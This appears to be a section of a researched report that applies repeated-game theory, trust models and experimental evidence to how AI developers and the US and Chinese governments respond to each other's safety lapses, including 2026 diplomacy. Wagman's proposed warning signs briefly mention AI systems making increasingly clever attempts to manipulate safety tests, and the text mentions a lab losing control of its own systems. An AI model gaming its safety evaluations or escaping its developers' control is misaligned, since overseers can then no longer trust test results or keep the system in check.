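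Win-stay, lose-shift can be exploited because it tries cooperation again after every mutual defection. A rival that always defects receives alternating payoffs of 5 and 1, which give a higher discounted total than the steady 3 from mutual cooperation at any δ below 1. The rule would also be a bad guide for a developer that removed a safeguard by accident and went unpunished, because following it would mean leaving the safeguard off.

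Tit-for-two-tats overlooks any single lapse, so one error of either kind triggers no retaliation. A rival can exploit this, as TESTER did. A rival that lapses every second round averages 4 points per round, while the patient player averages 1.5.

Axelrod saw a generous player lose in this way in 1988, when he had two defense specialists play before an audience at a US-Soviet conference. Each move had a one-in-six chance of coming out wrong, and players knew only about their own errors. The American, Catherine Kelleher, defected six times in nine moves. The Soviet player, Sergei Blagovolin, attributed most of these defections to error, but only one was an error. Kelleher had expected him to be forgiving and made the other five on purpose. She won by 25 points to 15. Axelrod calculated that they would have scored 27 and 22 if both had played tit-for-tat and shown contrition after their own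 errors.

### The remedies in a noisy tournament

Wu and Axelrod tested these ideas against the 63 programs from Axelrod's second tournament. Each move had a 1% chance of error, and games averaged 151 moves. Generous tit-for-tat, set to forgive only 10% of lapses, scored higher than all 63 programs. Contrite tit-for-tat scored higher than all but five. Win-stay lose-shift did worse than 55 of them, and a generous version of it did worse than 48. Both versions of tit-for-tat also did well at error rates from 0.1% to 10%, and the contrite version did slightly better than the generous one at rates above 1%.

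The ranking changed when Wu and Axelrod let successful strategies spread. Contrite tit-for-tat was in the lead by the thousandth generation and made up 97% of the population by the two-thousandth, while generous tit-for-tat faded after some early success. Both versions of win-stay lose-shift had almost vanished by the hundredth.

Generosity did better at first because most of the original programs could not correct their own mistakes, and a generous player can end an echo of retaliation no matter who started it. As those programs died out, the remaining players increasingly corrected their own errors, so generous players needlessly lost points by forgiving others' lapses. Rival AI developers are probably closer to the first situation, because each has only a few counterparts and cannot count on them to admit an accident and accept the retaliation.

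The simulated errors were also as likely to turn a defection into cooperation as the reverse. Signorino (1996) studied errors that run in only one direction. When errors made cooperation look like defection, easily provoked strategies fell into alternating retaliation or permanent defection, though generosity and contrition could reduce this. When errors made defection look like cooperation, they helped forgiving players escape such feuds but also exposed them to exploitation. AI rivals face both kinds of error, since an outsider can mistake an innocent release for a defection and can also fail to notice that a developer never applied a safeguard to its internal models.

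### How people play when moves go wrong

People become more patient when they know errors happen. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 volunteers at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round each time. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the treatment. In the main treatments, one move in eight came out as the opposite of what the player chose. Players were told when this happened to their own move, but they could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

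At the lowest benefit, constant defection was the only equilibrium. It was also the most common strategy and the best paid, and people cooperated in 32% of moves. At the three higher benefits, where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated in 49% to 61% of moves. Fudenberg and colleagues also varied the error rate at the highest benefit, where two cooperators received 6 units each and a lone defector received 8 while its partner lost 2:

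| | No errors | 1 move in 16 | 1 move in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative moves overall | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Cooperated right after a partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after retaliating | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Estimated share using tit-for-tat | 14% | 4% | 7% |
| Estimated share waiting for two or three defections in a row, then punishing once | 0% | 66% | 29% |

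Many participants said afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was an error. Others used a lenient form of grim trigger, overlooking one or two rounds with a defection before defecting permanently. Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign of win-stay lose-shift, even in the treatment where it was an equilibrium.

Waiting for a second defection before retaliating worked well, at least among these players. At the highest benefit and an error rate of one in eight, tit-for-two-tats had an expected score of 29.7 per game, against 21.0 for constant defection, which 23% of players still used. Strict tit-for-tat was close behind at 29.0, probably because most partners were lenient and games lasted only about eight rounds, so few cycles of retaliation lasted long. A player who defected once at the start and then played tit-for-two-tats would have scored 29.73, slightly more than anyone else,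 but hardly anyone tried this. Developers with more at stake and professional strategists might look harder for such ways to exploit lenient partners.

Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study's main result in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar also found, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, that errors reduced people's cooperation with a partner who played strict tit-for-tat. But Fudenberg's volunteers knew from their instructions exactly how often moves went wrong, an advantage that AI developers lack.

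### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Some rivals never observe each other's moves. Green and Porter (1982), in *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information*, analyzed a cartel whose members secretly decide how much to produce and see only the market price. A low price may mean that a member has overproduced or that demand is weak. Their solution is a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, every firm abandons restraint for a fixed number of periods and then returns to the agreement.

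In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so weak demand causes every price war, and the firms can work this out. They still have to go through with the price war, because if they excused low prices whenever they believed each other innocent, any firm could overproduce and blame weak demand.

The same logic applies to two developers that learn about each other only through an alarm both can see. Suppose the alarm sounds in 80% of rounds in which one developer lapses and in 20% of rounds in which both comply. After an alarm, both drop their safeguards for a set number of rounds and then start over. At δ = 0.9, a developer that lapses gains 2 points immediately and raises the chance of punishment by 60 percentage points. The punishment must last at least four rounds to deter a lapse.

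Two honest developers would then have five rounds of restraint on average before a false alarm led to four rounds without safeguards. Each could expect about 22.4 points over the whole run, compared with 30 if they could observe each other perfectly. Permanent retaliation would cut this to 17.1, because the first false alarm would end the agreement for good. A limited punishment is therefore much better than an unlimited one, but with an alarm this unreliable, two developers that never cheat would still go without safeguards 44% of the time. That is a strong reason to use some other penalty where unguarded models endanger the public.

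Arms races are more complicated because moves come in degrees. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke examine states that try to influence each other's policies through actions rather than formal negotiation. They simulate a race in which each state already builds weapons at the rate that suits it best and perceives the other's behavior with a bias. Under one of their strategies, cautious reciprocity, a state answers a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. It compares its rival's latest change in arms with its own earlier change. If the rival appears to be reciprocating, the state copies the rival's change. Otherwise it moves only halfway from its own last change toward the rival's.

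Bias does more damage than random error because it doesn't average out. If two states copied each other exactly but each overestimated the other's build-up by 10%, the build-up would nearly double in seven moves. Axelrod suggests answering with somewhat less than the provocation, and a reply of nine-tenths of the perceived build-up would slightly more than cancel the exaggeration. Downs and Rocke warn that a bias larger than the one they assumed would make tacit bargaining "almost impossible", and that assuming a smaller one would be "historically naive".

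### How much an alarm proves

A developer seldom knows in advance whether its counterpart is honest, so it also has to estimate how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose 10% of counterparts are lapsing, and the alarm again catches 80% of lapses and sounds falsely for 20% of those that comply. Among 100 counterparts, the 10 that are lapsing set off 8 alarms and the 90 that are complying set off 18. Only 8 of the 26 alarms are real, so the probability that an alarm indicates a lapse is about 31%.

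A second alarm from an independent source raises the probability that the counterpart is lapsing to 64%, and a third raises it to 88%. Three news stories based on the same leaked document count as one alarm. The absence of an alarm is more informative in this example, since it leaves the probability below 3%.

How much proof a developer should require before responding depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let H be the harm from retaliating against an innocent counterpart and L the harm from leaving a real lapse unanswered. Retaliation is worthwhile if the probability of a lapse exceeds H/(H + L). If H is twice L, that threshold is 2/3, and even two independent alarms fall just short of it. A private request for an explanation does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. If that harm is a twentieth of L, the threshold for asking is about 5%, which a single alarm easily exceeds.

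The rule of waiting for proof conflicts with Green and Porter's result. In their equilibrium everyone expects compliance, so no alarm could prove a lapse. A developer that waited for proof would never retaliate, and its rival could cheat without being punished. To keep the threat of retaliation credible, the two sides have to agree in advance what evidence will trigger it, and then retaliate even when they suspect that the alarm is false.

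The two sides can still choose a rule that seldom punishes compliance. Suppose the developers in the earlier example have two independent alarms and retaliate only if both sound in the same round. A lapse now triggers retaliation 64% of the time, and compliance triggers it 4% of the time. The difference is still 60 percentage points, so a given punishment deters as well as before, but false punishments are only a fifth as common. Three rounds of punishment are enough, and the run is worth 28.2 points to each side instead of 22.4. The stricter standard of proof doesn't weaken deterrence here, though it would if lapses rarely set off both alarms.

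### Misleading signals about AI

Evidence about whether a rival is keeping its AI commitments is often weak. Suppose two developers have agreed to cap the size of their training runs, and one announces a sudden jump on a benchmark, a standard test of what models can do. The other may suspect a secret run above the cap, but a better algorithm, more computing time per question, or test questions that had leaked into the training data could produce the same jump. If compliant developers announce such jumps nearly as often as cheats do, the announcement should barely change anyone's opinion of whether the developer cheated.

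A missing safety report is better evidence because the accused developer can easily supply it. Suppose that 10% of developers skip their promised tests, and that 90% of those developers miss the deadline for publishing a report, as do 30% of the developers that ran the tests. If a report is missing, there is then a 25% probability that the developer skipped the tests. The rival asks for the report and waits a month. If 90% of the late developers that ran the tests respond, but only 20% of those that skipped them do, continued silence raises the probability to 73%. The request also gives a developer that forgot to publish a chance to repair its lapse before anyone retaliates, as a contrite player would. A published report would still not settle whether the safeguards work, which is harder to establish.

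A leaked count of a rival's AI chips may include chips that the rival has ordered but not installed, or chips that serve customers and aren't used for training. Someone may also have planted the count. Downs, Rocke and Siverson list deliberate misrepresentation, along with poor intelligence, among the sources of uncertainty in arms races in *Arms Races and Cooperation*. Correcting a false count is harder for the accused developer than publishing a report, because rivals would have little reason to believe it and it may not want to reveal its real capacity. An inspector whom both sides trust could check the count without publishing it.

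A suspicious developer also cannot simply add these signals together, because they may share an innocent cause. A rival that buys many chips to serve its customers may use some of them to give its models more computing time on a benchmark, raising their scores. Treating the chip count and the benchmark jump as two independent alarms would then exaggerate the case against the rival.

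## Trust: what a lapse says about the other side's aims

Even a proven lapse can have more than one explanation. A developer that skipped its promised tests may want mutual restraint but have mismanaged its part, in which case it will probably keep its commitment next time. Or it may have been waiting for a chance to get ahead, in which case it will lapse again whenever doing so is to its advantage.

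The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of cooperation around this uncertainty in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. He defines trust as one side's belief that the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A trustworthy side has stag hunt payoffs, and an untrustworthy one has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. A tit-for-tat player can cooperate without this kind of trust, even with a rival it knows to be greedy, because it expects fear of retaliation to deter the rival from defecting.

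### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose two governments have agreed to cap their largest training runs. For a trustworthy government, mutual restraint is worth 4, breaking the cap alone 3, mutual defection 2 and lone restraint 0. Let p be the probability it gives to the other government being trustworthy, and assume for now that trustworthy governments keep the cap and untrustworthy ones break it. Keeping the cap is then worth 4p. Breaking it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Keeping it is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means

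p ≥ 2/3.

This is the trust threshold, the lowest probability that the other side prefers mutual restraint at which restraint is still one's own best choice. For any stag hunt it is

p ≥ (P − S)/[(R − T) + (P − S)].

The threshold depends heavily on S, the payoff for lone restraint. If holding back alone would give the other government a decisive lead, lowering S from 0 to −4, the threshold rises to 6/7, or 86%. Two governments can have the same opinion of each other and still disagree about keeping the cap, because one has more to lose if it is wrong.

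Each government also needs to believe that the other trusts it. A trustworthy government that doubts its partner will break the cap out of caution, which looks the same from outside as breaking it out of greed.

### How one lapse can end restraint

Suppose a government is 80% sure that its counterpart is trustworthy. Trustworthy governments lapse 20% of the time, through accidents or companies they fail to control. Untrustworthy ones lapse 60% of the time and appear to comply otherwise. Among 100 such counterparts, 16 of the 80 trustworthy ones would lapse, and so would 12 of the 20 untrustworthy ones. A counterpart that has lapsed is therefore trustworthy with probability 16/28, or about 57%. That is below the threshold for keeping the cap, so the government abandons it.

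Allowing for these lapses does not change the threshold. A government that is two-thirds sure of its counterpart expects it to keep the cap with probability 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, which is again 2/3.

The table shows how the belief that the counterpart is trustworthy changes with its record. Each lapse cuts the odds to a third of what they were, and each kept promise doubles them.

| Counterpart's record | Odds that it is trustworthy | Probability | Keep the cap? |
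|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4 to 1 | 80% | Yes |
| One kept promise | 8 to 1 | 89% | Yes |
| One lapse | 4 to 3 | 57% | No |
| One kept promise and one lapse | 8 to 3 | 73% | Yes |
| Two lapses | 4 to 9 | 31% | No |

A lapse is most dangerous at the start of an agreement, before either side has a record. One kept promise would repair the damage, but a government that drops the cap after the first lapse may never see one, because its counterpart then has a reason to drop the cap too. If both governments are trustworthy but would each drop the cap after a first lapse, there is a 36% chance that at least one lapses in the first round and ends an agreement both wanted.

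Recovery from a misperception depends partly on who can see the evidence behind it. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, private ones can trap the two sides in conflict, and limited memory produces cycles of conflict. For example, if both governments can see the same misleading satellite photograph, the accused government at least knows what it has to explain.

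### Opposite replies to the same lapse

Robert Jervis described two models of conflict between rival states in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, both states mainly want security. Each arms to protect itself, the other sees this as hostile and arms too, and both end up less safe. The standard example is Europe before 1914. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and tests how much its rival will tolerate. Concessions convince it that the rival is weak, as the Munich agreement of 1938 is supposed to have convinced Hitler.

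A government that believes it is in a spiral should answer a lapse with reassurance, because punishment would confirm the other side's fears. If it believes it faces an aggressor, it should punish the lapse, because patience would invite another. Jervis pointed out that the firmness deterrence theorists advise makes a spiral worse. Reassuring an aggressor is equally harmful. The right response therefore depends on the other side's intentions, but the lapse alone may be weak evidence of them. In the example above, the lapse is nearly as likely to have come from a trustworthy government as from an untrustworthy one.

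Other evidence can separate the two situations, if each would produce it at a different rate:

| What to look at | A side that fears falling behind | A side that wants to exploit restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer to a private question about the lapse | Usually explains and repairs it | Usually denies or stalls |
| Its conduct after the other side punishes it | Often speeds up | Often backs down |
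| Its conduct after the other side holds back | Often holds back too | Presses its advantage |
| An inspection that would protect its secrets | Has reason to accept | Has reason to refuse |

None of this evidence is conclusive. A frightened government may refuse inspectors because it thinks they are spies, and a patient exploiter may hold back for years until it has enough to gain. Seeing how the other side reacts to punishment or restraint also requires trying one of them, and a wrong guess does harm.

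Kydd thinks mistrust is more often justified than mistaken. In his models, two trustworthy sides that learn sensibly from each other usually come to trust each other, so when relations deteriorate, at least one side is probably untrustworthy. He reads the early Cold War this way, with a fairly trusting United States facing a Soviet Union that may well have wanted to expand. His conclusion depends on both sides weighing the evidence without bias, and psychologists have found that rivals often don't.

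### Why the other side looks worse than it is

People tend to blame a rival's bad behavior on its character and their own on their circumstances. Daniel Heradstveit found this pattern in interviews with Arab and Israeli elites in the 1970s. In AI, an American official might attribute a late Chinese safety report to a habit of secrecy and a late American one to an overworked testing team.

Suppose the government in the example above has this bias. It underestimates how often accidents happen and assumes that a trustworthy counterpart would lapse only 5% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. After one lapse, its trust falls from 80% to 25% instead of 57%. The government would then need to see three kept promises in a row for its trust to rise back above the threshold, when one should have been enough.

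Rivals also discount each other's good behavior. Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary made it. In 1986 Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for deep nuclear cuts by both superpowers. Of those told that the plan came from Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favored the United States, compared with 44% of those told that it came from Mikhail Gorbachev. Some of this discount is reasonable, since an adversary is unlikely to propose something that hurts it. But anyone who discounts every concession will never learn that the adversary has changed.

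Ole Holsti described an extreme case in his 1962 study of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s. When Dulles saw the Soviet Union becoming less hostile, he took this as a sign of weakness, and his general opinion of it hardly changed. In the example, a kept promise would then no longer double the odds, but a lapse would still cut them to a third, so trust could only fall.

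### Signals that an untrustworthy side would not send

A side that wants to be believed can send a costly signal, an act with drawbacks that would deter an impostor. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) finds that trustworthy sides can reassure each other this way if they are willing to run greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are.

Good behavior is a useful sign of trustworthiness only if enough is at stake. Suppose the two governments' dealings consist of an opening move and everything that follows, and a share α of all the payoffs depends on the opening. An untrustworthy government would get 5 for breaking the cap alone and otherwise has the same payoffs as before. Against a trustworthy partner, it could behave well in the opening and cheat afterwards, which is worth 4α + 5(1 − α), or 5 − α. Or it could cheat at once and face mutual defection afterwards,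 which is worth 5α + 2(1 − α), or 2 + 3α. Pretending to be trustworthy is worth more unless α is at least 3/4. If α is only a tenth, pretending earns 4.9 and cheating at once earns 2.3, so an untrustworthy government would behave well in the opening too.

With α at 3/4, a trustworthy government that keeps the cap in the opening gets 4 in total from a trustworthy partner and 0.5 from an untrustworthy one, since it can stop once it has seen the partner cheat. If it breaks the cap at once, it gets 2.75 and 2. Keeping the cap is better as long as its trust is at least 6/11, or about 55%. The government whose trust had fallen to 57% after a lapse was too suspicious to keep a long-term commitment, but it should still be willing to take this risk once. (The calculation leaves out accidental lapses, which would raise the bar.)

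Kydd's main historical case is Gorbachev, whose unilateral military cuts in the late 1980s eventually persuaded even suspicious Americans because an expansionist leader would not have made them. Scholars have long disagreed about whether such signals work reliably. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe offensive realists, who think that states have to assume the worst about each other, and opponents who think that well-meaning states can always find a signal that involves enough sacrifice to be credible without being too risky to send. They note that little empirical work had addressed the question.

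### What the United States and China accuse each other of

Relations between the United States and China over AI in 2026 show how hard it is to infer a country's aims from its conduct. The main American complaint is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of someone else's. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on September 8 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models this way. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. China called the accusation "groundless".

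China complains that Washington uses safety and security as pretexts for holding it back. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Beijing accuses the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development. He wrote that pacing the technology worldwide would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping US restrictions on advanced chips. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

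Chinese officials had accused the United States of being unreliable well before this. In May 2025 the two governments agreed in Geneva to suspend most of the tariffs they had just imposed on each other. On May 30 Donald Trump wrote that China had "totally violated" the agreement, and American officials complained that it was holding back exports of rare earths. On June 2 China's commerce ministry answered that Washington had undermined the Geneva consensus. It cited new American guidance against the use of Chinese AI chips, a halt to sales of chip-design software and a plan to revoke Chinese students' visas. Each government thought it was responding to the other's breach.

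The Chinese foreign ministry's 2022 paper *Reality Check* listed international agreements that the United States had left, including the Paris climate agreement and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The Iranian example is awkward for Washington because Trump abandoned the deal in 2018 after international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that an American commitment may not outlast the president who made it, even if China complies.

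Neither government had promised the other to prevent distillation or to sell chips, so most of the 2026 accusations are poor evidence about whether either keeps its word. The conduct is better evidence of aims, but it is still ambiguous. A country would copy a rival's models and withhold its own best chips whether it feared falling behind or planned to dominate. The accused firms' behavior is also weaker evidence of Beijing's intentions than of their own, unless the American agencies are right about what Beijing knew.

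### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Lim and Kok reported that Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue at their May meeting in Beijing but did not formalize it. On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, then told reporters that the dialogue was established and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the American side had kept chip controls out of the proposal and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. China's commerce ministry counted the discussion during that round of trade talks as the first AI dialogue, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

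Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The official Chinese list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains one item on AI. The two sides agreed to establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text is almost the same, except that it uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and says the exchange would take place by November.

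Neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or limits what either country may build. The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) made the agreement sound like more than that by comparing the channel to a nuclear hotline, though the article quotes both texts accurately. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, was more sober. It reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs but that analysts considered the small steps worthwhile.

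By November, Bessent had said that the dialogue would let the two governments share methods for testing advanced models and that the channel would carry direct alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

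### The Shenzhen meeting

That meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19, during new quarrels. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned on November 12 amid allegations about his relationship with a woman said to be a Chinese spy. Beijing denied that she was a spy, according to Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*.

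The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, described Xi's position in more general terms. In its Russian-language report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should step up coordination, prevent AI risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. The military agreement is therefore best treated as an American official's account, not as a text that both governments have published. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate exchange due in November.

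The leaders' personal relations were much warmer than those between their governments. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". By Kydd's standard these are weak signals. A leader who intended to race ahead in AI could make the same gesture just as easily, and a promise that depends on both men staying in office gives little assurance about their successors.

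Signing up to the incident channel is nearly as easy, but using it could reveal more. If Washington alerted Beijing to an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, it would be admitting that a leading American laboratory had lost control of its own systems. A Chinese alert would be just as embarrassing to Beijing. A government that wanted only to look cooperative would be tempted to stay silent, so a prompt and honest alert would be some evidence that the government sending it wanted more than to look cooperative.

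### Whether trust has to come first

George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Lim and Kok that, for any serious agreement on AI, "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built." Two months later he told Ng that both sides might start with something easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build confidence. The trust threshold supports his first point, at least for commitments such as a cap on training runs, where holding back alone would put a side at a disadvantage. His second point is weaker, because a government that planned to exploit American restraint on AI would still be happy to buy American soybeans. A successful farm deal is therefore little evidence of its aims in AI.

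Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow and former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes a pact designed to work without trust. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) suggests that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as rapid growth in AI research carried out by AI on its own, increasingly clever attempts to manipulate safety tests, or unusual jumps in computing. When these appear faster than safeguards improve, both sides would slow or pause specified work. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance becomes the sensible choice.

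Verification lowers the trust threshold in the stag hunt. If inspections caught cheating early enough to make lone restraint worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2, and a government whose trust had dropped to 57% after a lapse could keep the cap. If the penalties for cheating also brought the payoff for breaking the cap alone below 4, even a government that had wanted to exploit its partner would prefer mutual restraint. But a government that was only 40% sure of its counterpart would still refuse at a threshold of 1/2, unless those penalties led it to trust the counterpart more. Verification therefore replaces only part of the trust needed, and how much depends on how quickly the technical checks work.

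Incident alerts may already require almost no trust. A government that sends an honest alert and gets nothing back loses little beyond some embarrassment and some information. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism does not require "strategic mutual trust", only an acknowledgment of shared vulnerabilities, and that agreed contacts and procedures would help each side establish the facts early in a crisis. But the history of such lines is discouraging. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted that the two sides would use the new channel effectively. He also noted that it left out the companies, which would probably be the first to know of an incident.

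Some safety work requires neither trust nor verification. Each government can make its own developers protect their models from theft and test them for dangerous abilities. This benefits its own people whatever the other government does, so the decision doesn't depend on what it expects from the other side. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University argued before the September summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but that the leaders could do without one. She told the Associated Press it would be enough for them to create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Domestic rules can also reassure a rival, since a government that restrains its own companies for its own reasons shows what it wants. But these rules don't bring about a pause that demands sacrifices neither side would make alone, and they cannot protect a country from an unguarded model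 built in the other.

Others think it is a mistake to engage an unreliable partner at all. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, and Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, argued in *No Substitute for Victory*, a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay, that Washington was giving up long-term advantage for a short-term thaw with Beijing. They were writing about the whole relationship, but the argument carries over to AI. If Beijing sees talks mainly as a way to loosen chip controls or slow American laboratories, every concession made to keep the talks going rewards that strategy. This is Jervis's deterrence model, which would be the right one if the Chinese government preferred exploiting American restraint to matching it.

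The objection is strongest against a deal that trades something hard to take back, such as advanced chips, for a promise that nobody can check. It is much weaker against the arrangements of 2026, in which the United States conceded almost nothing. In November, Bessent defended the agreement on human control of military decisions while insisting that American laboratories stay ahead and that the chip restrictions stay in place. This position protects the United States if China turns out to be untrustworthy. It also gives Beijing more of the evidence it already cites that Washington wants to keep China down, and the November restrictions came three days before the presidents met.

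## How people and governments respond to the other side's lapses

A government that followed the trust threshold would estimate probabilities before it responded to a lapse. People under pressure may do something simpler, such as copying whatever the other side just did. Researchers have looked for this habit in laboratory games, twentieth-century wars and opinion polls.

### An AI race in the laboratory

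Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied the question for AI in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, whose payoffs served earlier as an example of deadlock. They recruited paid participants through the website Prolific and paired them as rival companies in a technological race. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step. Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and earned it 1.4 units more than Safe that round, whatever the rival did.

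The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average length was nine rounds. The company in front won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose all its earnings. The risk was the winner's share of Unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group that had been Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

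The table shows how this risk changes the game. It gives a player's expected total score when each player repeats its first choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Safe against a Safe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

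At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the best reply is to match the rival, as in the stag hunt, so a player in those groups could have copied an Unsafe rival because it was the best reply, not out of anger.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their play would be related to their general taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles. Neither prediction held. The final analysis covered 338 participants. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%, and 64% of the time at 10%, a level the researchers added later.

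They then searched the data for other patterns, so these findings are more tentative than a confirmed prediction. The clearest was that players tended to play Unsafe after their rival had. For a player who had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of an Unsafe reply (a logistic regression coefficient of about 0.6), which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

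The size of this effect depends on the statistical model, so 0.6 is not a settled estimate. The researchers had registered in advance a type of model that gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play. In that model, the coefficient fell to 0.28 and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). This doesn't rule out copying, because two strangers who develop a shared habit have probably influenced each other in earlier rounds. Each move also depended on the whole history of the race, so the coefficients describe associations, not the causal effect of a single lapse.

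The evidence is weaker for the paper's title claim, that falling behind leads to Unsafe play. After a round in which both companies had been Safe, each extra step behind multiplied a player's odds of turning Unsafe by about 1.3. This effect was barely significant in the model that included players' first moves (p = 0.048) and not significant in the one that left them out (p = 0.113). After a round in which the player had been Unsafe, the pattern slightly reversed.

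In a race, unlike in Axelrod's tournaments, replying in kind can win back lost ground. If one company is Unsafe in the first round and Safe from then on, it finishes half a step ahead of a rival that is always Safe, and it takes the prize at little risk. One Unsafe round in reply would restore the tie. Players who copied an Unsafe move may therefore have wanted to catch up more than to punish, and the experiment cannot separate the two motives. The difference matters for AI because an apology might satisfy a developer that wanted to punish a lapse, but it would not help one that wanted to catch up.

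The players could also see their rival's last choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk on their screens, whereas an AI developer may not know whether its rival even ran a test. The stakes were a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the winner. A chief executive has far more to lose, and lawyers, regulators and employees can object to dropping a safeguard. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people copy a competitor's risky move even when they have no real company to defend, but it provides little evidence about how often a board of directors would do so.

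### People who cooperate only if others do

Players often copy each other in simpler games too. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They found that repetition affected how much people cooperated, and that cooperation was more likely where it could be an equilibrium. Fernández Domingos and Han note that researchers often infer versions of tit-for-tat from players' choices in these games, along with constant cooperation and constant defection. Players' risk preferences usually predict their strategies poorly in these games as well.

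Goodwill alone doesn't sustain cooperation in these games. In an earlier experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, cooperation fell to a low level as people gained experience with repeated games in which it could not be an equilibrium. Developers could likewise honor a shared commitment in their first few releases and then increasingly break it if the gain from a lapse were too large for any later response to offset.

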